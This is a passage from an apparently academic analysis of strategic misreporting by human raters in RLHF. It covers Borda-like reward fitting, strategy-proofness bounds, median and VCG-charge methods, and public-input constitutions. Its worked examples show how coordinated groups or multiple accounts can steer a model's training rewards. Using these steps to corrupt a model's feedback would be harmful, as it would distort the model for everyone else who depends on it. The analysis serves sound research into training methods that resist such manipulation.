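Cai and Li avoid the problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for all users. A developer can estimate it by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs. If μ is 0.7, a user who picks A 70 per cent of the time seems fully attentive, and one who picks A half the time seems to be guessing. But the second user may sincerely like B's style as much as A's, and a user who picks A only to promote it can seem attentive. The filter may work well against carelessness, its intended purpose, but it does not account for strategic answers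 or lasting differences of taste.

The same difficulty affects methods that compare several raters on the same question. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one hidden true preference. Their method estimates that preference together with each rater's reliability, which is the rate at which the rater gives the correct label, averaged over the possible true preferences. A rater who departs from the estimated preference 40 per cent of the time, whatever that preference is, scores 0.6, whether the cause is fatigue, strategy or an honest minority view. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. Still, the method gives less weight to raters who often disagree with it, and less weight in training to comparisons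 on which reliable raters are split. A developer who wants to learn what a divided community thinks, as in one version of Coyne's evidence role, should be measuring that division.

The election studies suggest that a better way to separate the three causes is to change the incentive and see who responds. A developer could ask raters to judge two similar sets of pairs, one for a survey that will not affect the model and one for training. Careless raters should be about equally erratic on both sets, and sincere dissenters should express the same view on both. Strategic raters should shift their training answers toward the outcome they want. The test works only if raters believe that the survey will not affect the model, because strategic raters who doubt this may misreport on both sets and look like sincere dissenters.

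## Can raters steer a model trained on their comparisons?

RLHF raters may be able to gain by misreporting, even though they compare only two outputs at a time and majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof. RLHF fits one reward for each output using all the comparisons together, rather than holding a separate vote on each pair, so a label on one pair also affects how other outputs compare with each other.

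### Winning one comparison by lying about another

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, and many raters compare every pair equally often. The first group in the table misreports by ranking b, the main rival to its favourite, last.

| Share of raters | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| 45% | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| 15% | c, b, a | c, b, a |

Sixty per cent of raters prefer b to a, and b gets the highest reward when everyone labels honestly. The first group changes this result by marking c as better whenever its members compare b and c. The next table shows how often each output wins its comparisons and the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits the labels. Only differences between rewards matter, so c's reward is set at zero.

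| Output | Wins, honest | Reward, honest | Wins, misreport | Reward, misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 62.5% | 1.58 | 62.5% | **0.76** |
| b | 72.5% | **1.90** | 52.5% | 0.48 |
| c | 15% | 0 | 35% | 0 |

The labels on a and b are all honest, and 60 per cent of them still favour b. Yet a now has the higher fitted reward, which implies that only 43 per cent of raters prefer b to a. Three rewards cannot match the labels on all three pairs at once, and the false labels on b and c have lowered b's reward.

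The next stage of training magnifies the change. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result, in which the model's probability of producing an output is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β is larger when the penalty for departing from the starting model is weaker. If all three outputs start equally likely and β is 10, honest labels make b about 25 times as likely as a, while the misreport makes a about 16 times as likely as b.

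Just over half of the first group, or slightly more than 20 per cent of all raters, would be enough to put *a* ahead. As in a vote with a clear favourite, the share needed is the same for a thousand raters as for a million. One rater among a million would have practically no effect.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Under the best-fitting rewards, each output's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the labels. If the predicted rate were too low, raising that output's reward would improve the fit. An output with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against any given rival, so the rewards rank the outputs by their average win rates, which are their Borda scores.

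Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF with raters who disagree. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to omit that information. The labels record which output a student prefers, but not that learning about Pell Grants might determine whether the student can afford college.

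In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that developers may end up using the Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from known properties of the Borda count that raters may have a reason to misreport, but they did not observe raters doing so.

Their experiments do show how much one set of labels can counteract another. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons mark the more helpful response and the other half the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response for 52 per cent of these prompts. Adding the harmlessness labels cut this to 25 per cent. These raters were following instructions,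 but a group of the same size with its own agenda could presumably shift the rewards as much.

### When the conditions fail

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of outputs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can give each output any reward, and a small penalty on large rewards. The penalty keeps rewards finite when one output always wins.

Real datasets rarely compare all pairs equally often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. If nine in ten comparisons in the example were between a and b, the same misreport would fail, and b would keep the highest reward. The first group could not make the misreport at all if the dataset contained no comparisons of b with c.

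Developers often replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the rewards. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda rule into Copeland's, which counts the majority contests each output wins. Under honest reporting, b beats both rivals. To prevent that, the first group has to reverse the 85 per cent majority for b over c, which takes more than 35 per cent of all raters instead of just over 20. Even then, the group only creates a cycle in which each output wins one contest. Using only the majority's choice therefore makes this misreport harder, but it also discards information about how divided the raters are.

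The assumption that each output can have any reward is the least realistic. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every output, so a label can change the rewards of outputs that no rater has compared. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that when rewards are weighted sums of an output's features, the fitted model can give the lower reward to an output that *every* rater prefers. Shared parameters let raters influence far more than the pairs they see, but also make it harder for them to predict what a false label will do.

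### The motive comes from seeking the highest reward

Fitting one reward to all the comparisons does not by itself let raters gain by misreporting. Suppose the finished model chose between the outputs in a random pair at the rates the fitted rewards predict. With honest labels, it would pick a 41.7 per cent of the time, b 48.3 per cent and c 10 per cent. After the misreport, it would still pick a, the first group's favourite, 41.7 per cent of the time, but b would fall to 35 per cent and c, the group's least favourite, would rise to 23.3 per cent.

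Each output's chance of being picked is proportional to its Borda total, so this is the strategy-proof lottery described earlier as the punishing rule. RLHF instead trains the model to favour the output with the highest reward, which amounts to the ordinary Borda rule that raters can manipulate. Raters should therefore have more reason to misreport as developers optimise harder against the reward.

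In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study models that choose between two options in this way. They find that pooled comparisons amount to a random dictatorship if the labels are noiseless and each rater has the same weight on every question. With noisy labels, raters can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

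### Exaggerating a preference

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study training methods that take account of this strength. They describe each output by d numbers, its *features*. A rater has a weight for each feature, and their utility from an output is the weighted sum of its features. Each of n raters labels m pairs of outputs, with the noise that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The method estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own labels. The method is strategy-proof if no rater can raise their expected utility by labelling as though they had different weights, whatever labels the others give.

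Suppose there are two features, detail and caution. Output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has (3/4, 0). Rater 1 cares only about detail and has weights (1, 0), while rater 2 cares only about caution and has weights (0, 1). The training method picks the output with the highest total utility.

| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest weights (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest weights (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
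| **Total with honest reports** | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, misreported weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after the misreport** | 0.50 | **0.75** |

Rater 1 gets b instead of a by pretending to dislike caution, which raises their utility from 1/2 to 3/4. A method called Pessimistic Social Welfare behaves this way with unlimited data. When data is limited, it guards against error by using the lowest total utility that fits the labels.

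The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the output that is best for the worst-off rater. Suppose rater 2 instead has weights (1/2, 1/2), so a is worth 0.5 to them and b is worth 0.375. With honest reports, the worst-off rater gets 0.5 from a and 0.375 from b, so the method picks a. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, and the method picks b.

In both cases, rater 1 prefers b to a and exaggerates only by how much. Rater 1 can convey this exaggeration through labels because the Bradley–Terry formula treats consistency as strength of preference. Rater 1 would mark b as better than a about 56 per cent of the time with the honest weights and 68 per cent of the time with the misreported ones. Majority voting is strategy-proof because it ignores strength of preference, and these methods lose that protection because they try to measure it.

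Kleine Buening and colleagues use an odd definition of honesty, under which a rater's labels must contain the right amount of noise. A rater who slightly prefers b and marks it every time has misreported under this definition, despite following the usual instruction to pick the better output. The definition is meant to keep strategic reporting separate from the correction of random errors, but it could make raters who are merely careful look strategic.

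### One rater against an indifferent group

A single rater can do great damage by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody else. Suppose output a is a useful answer to a question, and output b is a useless answer in verse that briefly mentions rater 1's favourite charity. The features are usefulness, mention of the charity, and verse.

The method caps each rater's total strength, measured as the length of their vector of weights, at 1. Rater 1 truly cares only about the charity, all the others care only about usefulness, and nobody cares about verse. In a version of the example with round numbers, b is worth 0.01 to rater 1, while a is worth nothing to rater 1 and about 1 to all the others combined.

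Rater 1 gains little by honestly stressing the charity, because b barely mentions it. Instead, they always mark the output with more verse as better, so the method estimates their weight on verse as 1. In the example, b's verse feature is slightly higher than a's usefulness feature, so b has the higher reported total and wins. The other raters' reports don't offset this, because they honestly report that they don't care about verse. Rater 1 gains 0.01, and the others together lose about 1.

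A rule that limits how much raters can gain by misreporting may therefore not limit the harm they do. An epsilon-strategy-proof method with an epsilon of 0.01 could still permit this misreport, which destroys about 99 per cent of the total utility.

Adding raters does not help in this example because each honest rater cares less about usefulness as the group grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each of them a weight of 1/(n − 1) on usefulness, so even a thousand of them have a combined weight no greater than one rater is allowed to claim. If each had a weight of 0.1 instead, 1,000 honest raters would have a combined weight of 100, and it would take about 100 people lying about verse to overturn the result. Protection therefore depends on how large the honest raters' combined weight is compared with the most that one rater can claim, so adding raters helps only if they also care about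 the result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also state the size of the loss misleadingly. They define welfare as the average utility per rater, but in this example they add up the utilities. By their definition, the loss is about 1/n, which shrinks as the group grows. The loss as a share of the best achievable welfare is about 99 per cent for a group of any size.

### What exact strategy-proofness costs

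Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a developer who responds by insisting on a method that is strategy-proof at every profile can greatly reduce the raters' average utility. If an output is worth at most 1 to any rater, then for any strategy-proof method there is some group of n raters whose average utility falls short of the best possible by about (n − 1)/n or more. The loss can be 90 per cent with ten raters and 99.9 per cent with a thousand.

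The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It gives each output a feature of its own, so a rater's weights can express any ranking. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost nothing. If the training method is strategy-proof, so is the voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities:

- *Only two outputs can ever win.* If there are at least four outputs, all the raters may agree that those two are nearly worthless.
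- *One rater is a dictator.* Suppose the dictator slightly prefers a to b, while everybody else likes b best and gets nothing from a. The method picks a, which has an average utility of 1/n, although b has an average of almost 1.

This argument is sound for a deterministic method that learns the raters' weights exactly. A method that learns from a limited number of noisy labels depends on chance, so the argument needs Gibbard's 1977 theorem on randomised rules instead. The proof has two gaps in this case.

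Kleine Buening and colleagues describe strategy-proof randomised rules as mixtures of dictatorships and duple rules, but Gibbard's theorem allows every strategy-proof *unilateral* rule, not just dictatorships. The difference matters for the case they use to prove the bound, in which each rater has a different favourite and all share the same second choice. Random dictatorship never picks the shared choice, so its average utility is 1/n. A rule that draws a rater at random and then picks that rater's first or second choice with equal probability is also strategy-proof, and belongs to the family of randomised scoring rules in *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*. It picks the shared choice half the time, so its loss is slightly under one half.

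A different case closes this gap. Suppose each rater ranks 99 outputs of their own above the shared one, and all 100 are worth almost 1 to that rater. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) restates Gibbard's theorem to include the condition that each rule in the mixture must itself be strategy-proof. A unilateral rule that treats all outputs alike therefore cannot give a lower-ranked output a better chance of winning than a higher-ranked one. The output in 100th place wins at most 1 per cent of the time, and longer lists make this chance arbitrarily small. Rules that favour certain outputs do no better in the worst case, because the shared output may be one they don't favour. With enough outputs, duple rules rarely pick the shared one either.

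The other gap is harder to close. Like the proof by Birrell and Pass, this one checks honesty for only one set of utilities per ranking. A randomised training method could also respond to how strongly raters prefer one output to another, and Gibbard's theorem does not cover such methods. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe characterising all strategy-proof rules of this kind as a long-standing open problem. The proof therefore establishes the bound of (n − 1)/n only for deterministic methods and, with the repair above, for randomised methods that use only rankings.

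### Why the bound gets worse as voting gets safer

The bound rises towards 1 as the group grows, while the share of all profiles at which most voting rules can be manipulated falls towards zero. Both results can hold because the bound is for the worst profile.

A method's loss at the worst profile can be much larger than its average loss across all profiles. One example is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite output of one fixed rater. Suppose there are ten outputs, and each rater's utility from each output is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The table compares the dictatorship's worst-case and average losses, both measured in utility per rater.

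| Raters | Loss at the worst profile | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.004 |

At the worst profile, the dictator overrules every other rater, so adding raters increases the number of people overruled. At a typical profile, the raters' random preferences largely cancel out, so all ten outputs have an average utility close to one half, and picking the wrong one lowers average utility only slightly.

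The average, like the manipulable share, depends on the assumption that preferences are independent. But real raters often agree, for instance that a clear answer is better than a confusing one. A dictator who shares their view does no harm, but one with unusual tastes could come close to the worst case.

The two results also concern different kinds of rules. The manipulable share applies to ordinary rules, such as Borda, while the bound applies to rules that never let a rater gain by misreporting. Adding raters can thus make it rarer for one person to manipulate an ordinary rule, while increasing the most the group could lose by using a rule that rules out manipulation.

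## Which training methods limit the gain from misreporting?

A method that never lets a rater gain by misreporting can deprive the group of most of the utility it could have had, so some researchers have looked for methods that keep the gain small. Other methods charge raters for their influence or give more weight to raters who have been accurate in the past.

### Taking the median of the raters' weights

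Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. It uses the model from the previous section, in which each output has d features and each rater has a weight for every feature. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's own m comparisons.
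2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set containing all the weights that the rater's labels leave plausible.
3. Choose one plausible set of weights for every rater and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible choice gives the set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest utility it could have under any plausible median, and pick the policy with the highest score.

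Suppose a policy can set one feature, detail, anywhere from −1 (terse) to 1 (thorough). Three raters have fitted weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, and each estimate could be off by up to 0.25. The median weight could then plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.45. Since moving detail in either direction from 0 might be wrong, the method sets it to 0.

If the second rater's true weight is 0.2, they prefer thorough answers, which are worth 0.2 to them instead of 0. They can get thorough answers by favouring detail more consistently in their labels until their fitted weight is 0.6. The plausible medians then range from 0.25 to 0.75, and the method sets detail to 1.

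This misreport helps only because the rater's weight is so close to zero that its sign is uncertain even with honest labels. In this example, a rater can gain at most about twice the margin of error. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces the margin of error and therefore the possible gain.

If every rater's weights were known exactly, the method would set each feature to its maximum when the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum when the median is negative. With an odd number of raters, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, which is strategy-proof if the features can vary independently.

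### When features conflict

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature values a policy can achieve fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. The model must therefore be able to set each feature anywhere in its range, whatever values the others take. With ten features, it must be able to produce all 1,024 combinations of highest and lowest values.

Language models often cannot do this. An answer cannot be as short as possible and also cover every exception. Suppose a model has to choose between a short answer with features (1, 0) and a complete one with features (0, 1), and three raters have these weights:

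| Rater | Brevity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Median** | **0.5** | **0.7** |

The model gives the complete answer because 0.7 is more than 0.5. If rater 1 claims a weight of 0.9 on brevity, that median rises to 0.9 and the model gives the short answer. This raises rater 1's utility from 0.1 to 0.5. This example uses the exact reported weights, so collecting more comparisons would not reduce the gain.

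The analysis leaves out the penalty that RLHF developers use to keep a model close to its starting point, and this penalty causes a similar problem. With a penalty, the amount of detail depends on the size of the median weight as well as its sign. A rater who slightly likes detail and doesn't care how far the model moves from its starting point then gains by claiming to like detail a lot. In a large group, one rater can usually move the median only a little, but everyone who likes detail has the same motive.

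The method also takes the features as given. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, note that researchers commonly extract them from one of the last layers of a language model. Such a layer usually has thousands of features, and there is no reason to expect their achievable combinations to form a box. Park and colleagues learn a smaller set of shared features from all the raters' comparisons, but strategic labels could then distort the features themselves.

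### How many comparisons does the median need?

If the box assumption holds, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove two bounds, which hold with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

gain from misreporting ≤ κ√(d/m)

loss of average utility ≤ √(d/n) + κ*n√(d/m).

Here κ measures how poorly a rater's comparisons cover the features that any policy might use, and κ* does the same for the best policy alone. If the two outputs in a pair nearly always contain the same amount of humour, the developer can learn little from the labels about how much the rater values humour. When the typical difference in a feature shrinks to a tenth, κ can grow tenfold, and the rater must label a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee. Raters cannot affect κ, because the developer chooses the pairs in advance.

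The bound on the gain depends on m, the number of comparisons per rater, and hardly at all on n, the number of raters. A rater can gain because their own labels don't fully determine their weights, and other raters' labels don't remove that uncertainty. The bound is for the worst case, in which the other raters are evenly split on a feature. A rater who doesn't know how the others have voted should expect to gain less in a large group, because even splits become rare as the group grows.

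The second term of the bound on the loss contains n, so m must grow faster than n² for the term to vanish. The table is calculated with d = 10 and all constants set to 1.

| Raters | First term | Comparisons per rater to bring the second term to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 billion |

Nobody labels ten million pairs, but in the Reddit summarisation dataset that Park and colleagues used, the five busiest workers each supplied at least 5,373 training comparisons. With that many, the bound on the gain from misreporting is about 0.04. For a volunteer who labels 20 pairs, it is about 0.7, which offers little protection. The paid workers who label the most are also probably the least interested in steering the model.

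This upper bound gives an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary, and it can be tightened. Kleine Buening and colleagues get the factor n by replacing one rater's estimated weights at a time and adding up the n resulting changes to the median. But if no estimate is off by more than h, the median is also off by at most h, however many raters there are. If each rater's comparisons cover all the features evenly, this argument replaces the factor n with about √d. In the example, this lowers the sufficient number of comparisons per rater from ten million to about ten thousand, for any number of raters.

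Setting the constants to 1 works in the opposite direction. The bounds contain a factor that rises steeply with the range of possible rewards, because a rater who almost always gives the same answer reveals little about how strongly they feel. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the factor is about 5, which multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 26.

### When everyone dislikes the result

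The first term of the loss bound, √(d/n), is meant to show that a large group loses little by using the median instead of the average. This is false in general. Suppose a third of the raters care mainly about each of three features:

| Share of raters | Detail | Caution | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| One third | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| One third | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| **Median** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** | **−0.1** |
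| **Average** | **0.27** | **0.27** | **0.27** |

Two thirds of the raters slightly dislike each feature, so the method sets all three to −1. Every rater then has a utility of −0.8. If the model set all three to 1 instead, every rater would have a utility of 0.8. Adding raters in the same proportions does not change this result.

The proof relies on a lemma that the median and average of random weights converge as the group grows. It bounds the chance that a weight is far from the average, but the median depends on the chance that a weight is slightly above or below the average, which the proof does not bound. The guarantee therefore needs the extra condition that the average and median are equal, which holds when the weights are distributed symmetrically.

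The same example shows that coalitions can manipulate the method even when it has all the reported weights. If the first two groups agree to support both detail and caution, both features win a majority. The utility of both groups rises from −0.8 to 1, while the third group's falls to −1.2.

### Charging raters for their influence

A developer who can charge raters money can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism instead of a median. VCG picks the output with the highest total reported utility and charges each rater for the harm they do to the others. The charge is the total utility the others would have had without that rater's report, minus what they have with it.

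In the two-rater example from the previous section, rater 1 replaced output a with output b by pretending to dislike caution. The table shows what happens if rater 1 has to pay.

| | Honest report | Misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Output chosen | a | b |
| Rater 1's utility from the output | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's utility from the output | 0.50 | 0 |
| Charge to rater 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Rater 1's utility after paying** | **0.50** | **0.25** |

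After the payment, rater 1's net utility is the two raters' combined utility minus an amount that rater 1's report cannot change. Rater 1 therefore does best when the combined utility is highest, and the mechanism achieves this if rater 1 reports honestly.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts these charges to RLHF. The method is meant for a few organisations, such as hospitals in one city, that share a model and the cost of training it. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The developer maximises the total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model.

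Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for instance by understating the reward it gives its least favourite output when that reward is positive. With charges that take the penalty into account, a group does best by reporting both its rewards and its size honestly, whatever the others report, and an honest group never ends up with negative utility. Sun and colleagues also show that for common penalties, any other charges that make honesty optimal differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A developer could therefore give raters a rebate, as long as their own answers don't affect it.

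The guarantee weakens slightly when the developer has only noisy versions of the reward models. If every reward is within ε of the one reported, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε, or 2ε per member. As with the median method, the limit depends on how accurately the developer learns each group's preferences.

Sun and colleagues tested their charges on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with two simulated groups. In the first test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, the groups valued different qualities in a summary. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group, but with charges, honesty gave the highest utility in every case they tested. To reduce training, they chose the final model from a fixed set of blends instead of searching all possible models.

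### When training does not find the best model

VCG charges make honesty optimal only if the developer finds the model that maximises the total. If training stops at a worse model, a rater may be able to improve the result by misreporting.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid this problem for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. Their mechanism generates a limited number of candidate replies, then draws one at random, with better odds for replies that advertisers value more. Each advertiser's charge, named after the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, depends on how its report changes these odds. Advertisers therefore do best by reporting honestly, even if the best possible reply is not among the candidates.

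Suppose two replies are equally likely, and only one advertiser cares which is drawn. The reply that names their brand is worth 1 to them, and the other is worth 0. The table shows the basic form of the charge, before an adjustment that Soumalias and colleagues add.

| Reported value | Chance of the brand's reply | Charge | Expected utility after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| **1 (honest)** | 73% | 0.11 | **0.62** |
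| 2 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.55 |

An exaggerated report buys better odds, but the extra charge is more than they are worth.

An and Du describe another approach from auction design, in which a developer trains a neural network to set the outcome and the charges. During training, the developer searches for each participant's best misreport and penalises the network for any gain it finds. If the search misses the best misreports, a more capable attacker can still gain by misreporting, even if the mechanism passed every test in training. An and Du list incentive guarantees and resistance to strategic manipulation among the open problems in the field.

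### What payments require

Charging works only if raters value the model in money and the charges use the right scale. Sun and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale, so in effect they assume what a unit of reward is worth. In the two-rater example, the misreport raises rater 1's utility from the output by 0.25 and costs 0.50. A campaigner who would pay ten times as much for the same improvement would value it at 2.50 and misreport anyway. If raters could state any value they liked, the richest would have the most influence.

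Most annotators also expect to be paid for their work, not charged for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical for this kind of training. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax raters or a company could reduce their pay, but their experiments test personalised reward models and ways of combining rewards, not these charges.

Park and colleagues' example shows why a developer might still want to charge raters. Raters give each of two answers a probability, and the developer takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the two to add up to 1. All raters but one report 20 per cent for the first answer and 80 per cent for the second. The last rater believes the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, but reporting this honestly gives a result of about 33 and 67. Reporting about 87 and 13 instead makes the result 60 and 40, even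 if there are a million other raters. Charging this rater for the harm to the others would remove the motive to misreport. Taking the plain average would require no charges and would limit each rater's effect on the result to 1/n, where n is the number of raters.

### Payments in a large group

When raters choose between two finished models, VCG charges only pivotal raters, whose reports change which model wins. Suppose each rater's stake is equally likely to be anything from $100 in favour of one model to $100 in favour of the other. Among a million raters, about one in 2,900 is pivotal and pays $33 on average, so the average charge across all raters is about one cent. If one model is clearly more popular, probably nobody pays. The charges are meant to remove the incentive to misreport, and they shrink as that incentive shrinks.

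Calculating them can take more work as the number of raters grows. For two finished models, it takes only arithmetic. But if the developer trains a new model on the reports, the formula requires an extra training run for each group, to find out what the others would have had without it. If a million raters are each treated as a separate group, that requires a million extra runs.

Sun and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the extra training. The developer can use versions of the model saved during the main run, which requires no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honest reporting. Or the developer can stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may mean paying some groups instead of charging them.

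Charges also fail to deter coalitions. Suppose 100 raters each prefer the first model by 0.5, and 60 each prefer the second by 0.1. If each of the 60 claims a preference of 1, the second model wins 60 to 50. If any one of them were left out, it would still win 59 to 50, so none of them is pivotal and none pays. They gain 6 in total, while the others lose 50.

One person with 60 accounts could do the same. If the 60 registered as a single group, they would have to pay 50 to gain 6. The charges therefore deter a group from overstating its size, but not from splitting into separate accounts.

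### Weighting raters by past accuracy

A developer can discourage misreporting by reducing a rater's influence instead of charging them money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust each rater's weight every round to identify the most accurate rater. They report that this makes honest feedback optimal. Under plain averaging, the total loss from failing to identify that rater grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while under their method it grows roughly in proportion to √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the average loss per round therefore falls to about a hundredth of its starting value. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the raters in this model care about the estimated reward, while real raters are more likely to care what the finished model does.

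An accuracy score works only for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a program runs or a date is right. On a question of values, the developer has to compare raters with something else, such as the majority view. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer cautious medical answers and 40 per cent prefer blunt ones, and a simple rule cuts a rater's weight by a tenth each time they disagree with the majority. After 20 such questions, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 40 per cent to about 7 per cent, even though every rater answered honestly. Raters in the minority would keep more influence by reporting what they expect the majority to say, at least on questions they care little about.

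Cai and Li's attentiveness filter has a different weakness, because it uses only how often a user picks the stronger of two models, not the prompts or the answers. A strategic user can label political questions dishonestly and adjust their other labels to match the overall rate expected of an attentive user, and the filter would then keep all their labels.

### Corrupted labels and dishonest raters

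Other researchers try to make RLHF robust to corrupted data. Kleine Buening et al. report that Mandal et al. assume an adversary has altered a fixed share of the samples, including the labels and the features of the outputs. Bukharin et al. and Cheng et al. consider only flipped labels. All three groups aim to learn a good model despite the corruption, whatever its cause.

A method can be robust to a small share of corrupted scores without making honesty optimal. If raters give scores from 0 to 1 and the developer averages them, corrupting 5 per cent of the scores moves the result by at most 0.05. Yet almost every rater can gain a little by exaggerating, and if they all do, the average can move by more than 0.2. A dictatorship, in which one rater decides the result, is strategy-proof but not robust, because anyone who gains access to that rater's account controls the result.

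Robustness to a fixed share of bad labels is the right goal against spam, faulty software or vandals, because they do not respond to incentives. It is less reliable against strategic raters, because the share of bad labels depends on how much they can gain by misreporting. A developer who plans for 5 per cent has no guarantee if an organiser persuades 20 per cent of raters to misreport. Methods that reward honesty assume that raters understand and pursue their own interests, so they may fail against a rater who wants to damage the model and is willing to pay the charge.

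## What follows for written rules drawn from public input?

Some developers ask members of the public how a model should behave and turn the answers into written rules. A participant who gets a sentence into those rules may affect every conversation the model has, so they could have a stronger motive to misreport than someone who labels a few pairs of answers. Three projects have published their procedures in detail, but none of their main accounts analyses misreporting. The incentives described here are therefore inferred from the procedures, not from observations of what participants did.

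### How three projects chose their rules

In 2023, the developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a model. During training, a second model judges which of two responses better fits a principle. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 people submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

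The organisers removed about three quarters of the statements, mostly because they were duplicate, irrelevant or unclear, and kept 275. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The organisers scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72. The organisers took statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723.

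This rule requires much more than a majority, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. A product of two shares can reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3 per cent of *each* group agrees.

Anthropic (2023) published a text of 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appear in the company's own constitution, but the text puts more weight on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. A small experimental model trained on the text showed less social bias than one trained on the company's constitution and performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

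OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each and ranked four possible responses to every prompt. A model ranked the same responses according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and a model each proposed changes to the Spec to reduce these disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

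*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same study. Participants also rated six criteria, such as "stay neutral", for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. OpenAI released the results as research data, not as rules for its models.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Collective alignment | CoVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | about 1,000, in 19 countries | the same people |
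| What they reported | votes on short statements | rankings of four responses | ratings of criteria |
| How the result was chosen | agreement in both opinion groups | drafting and internal review | highest average ratings |
| What changed | a new constitution of 75 principles | some passages of the Model Spec | up to four criteria for each of 986 prompts |

### Voting on one clause at a time

The simplest selection rule includes every clause that reaches a fixed level of approval, such as 70 per cent. This rule accepts or rejects each clause separately, so anyone who judges each clause on its own merits does best by answering honestly, as in majority voting.

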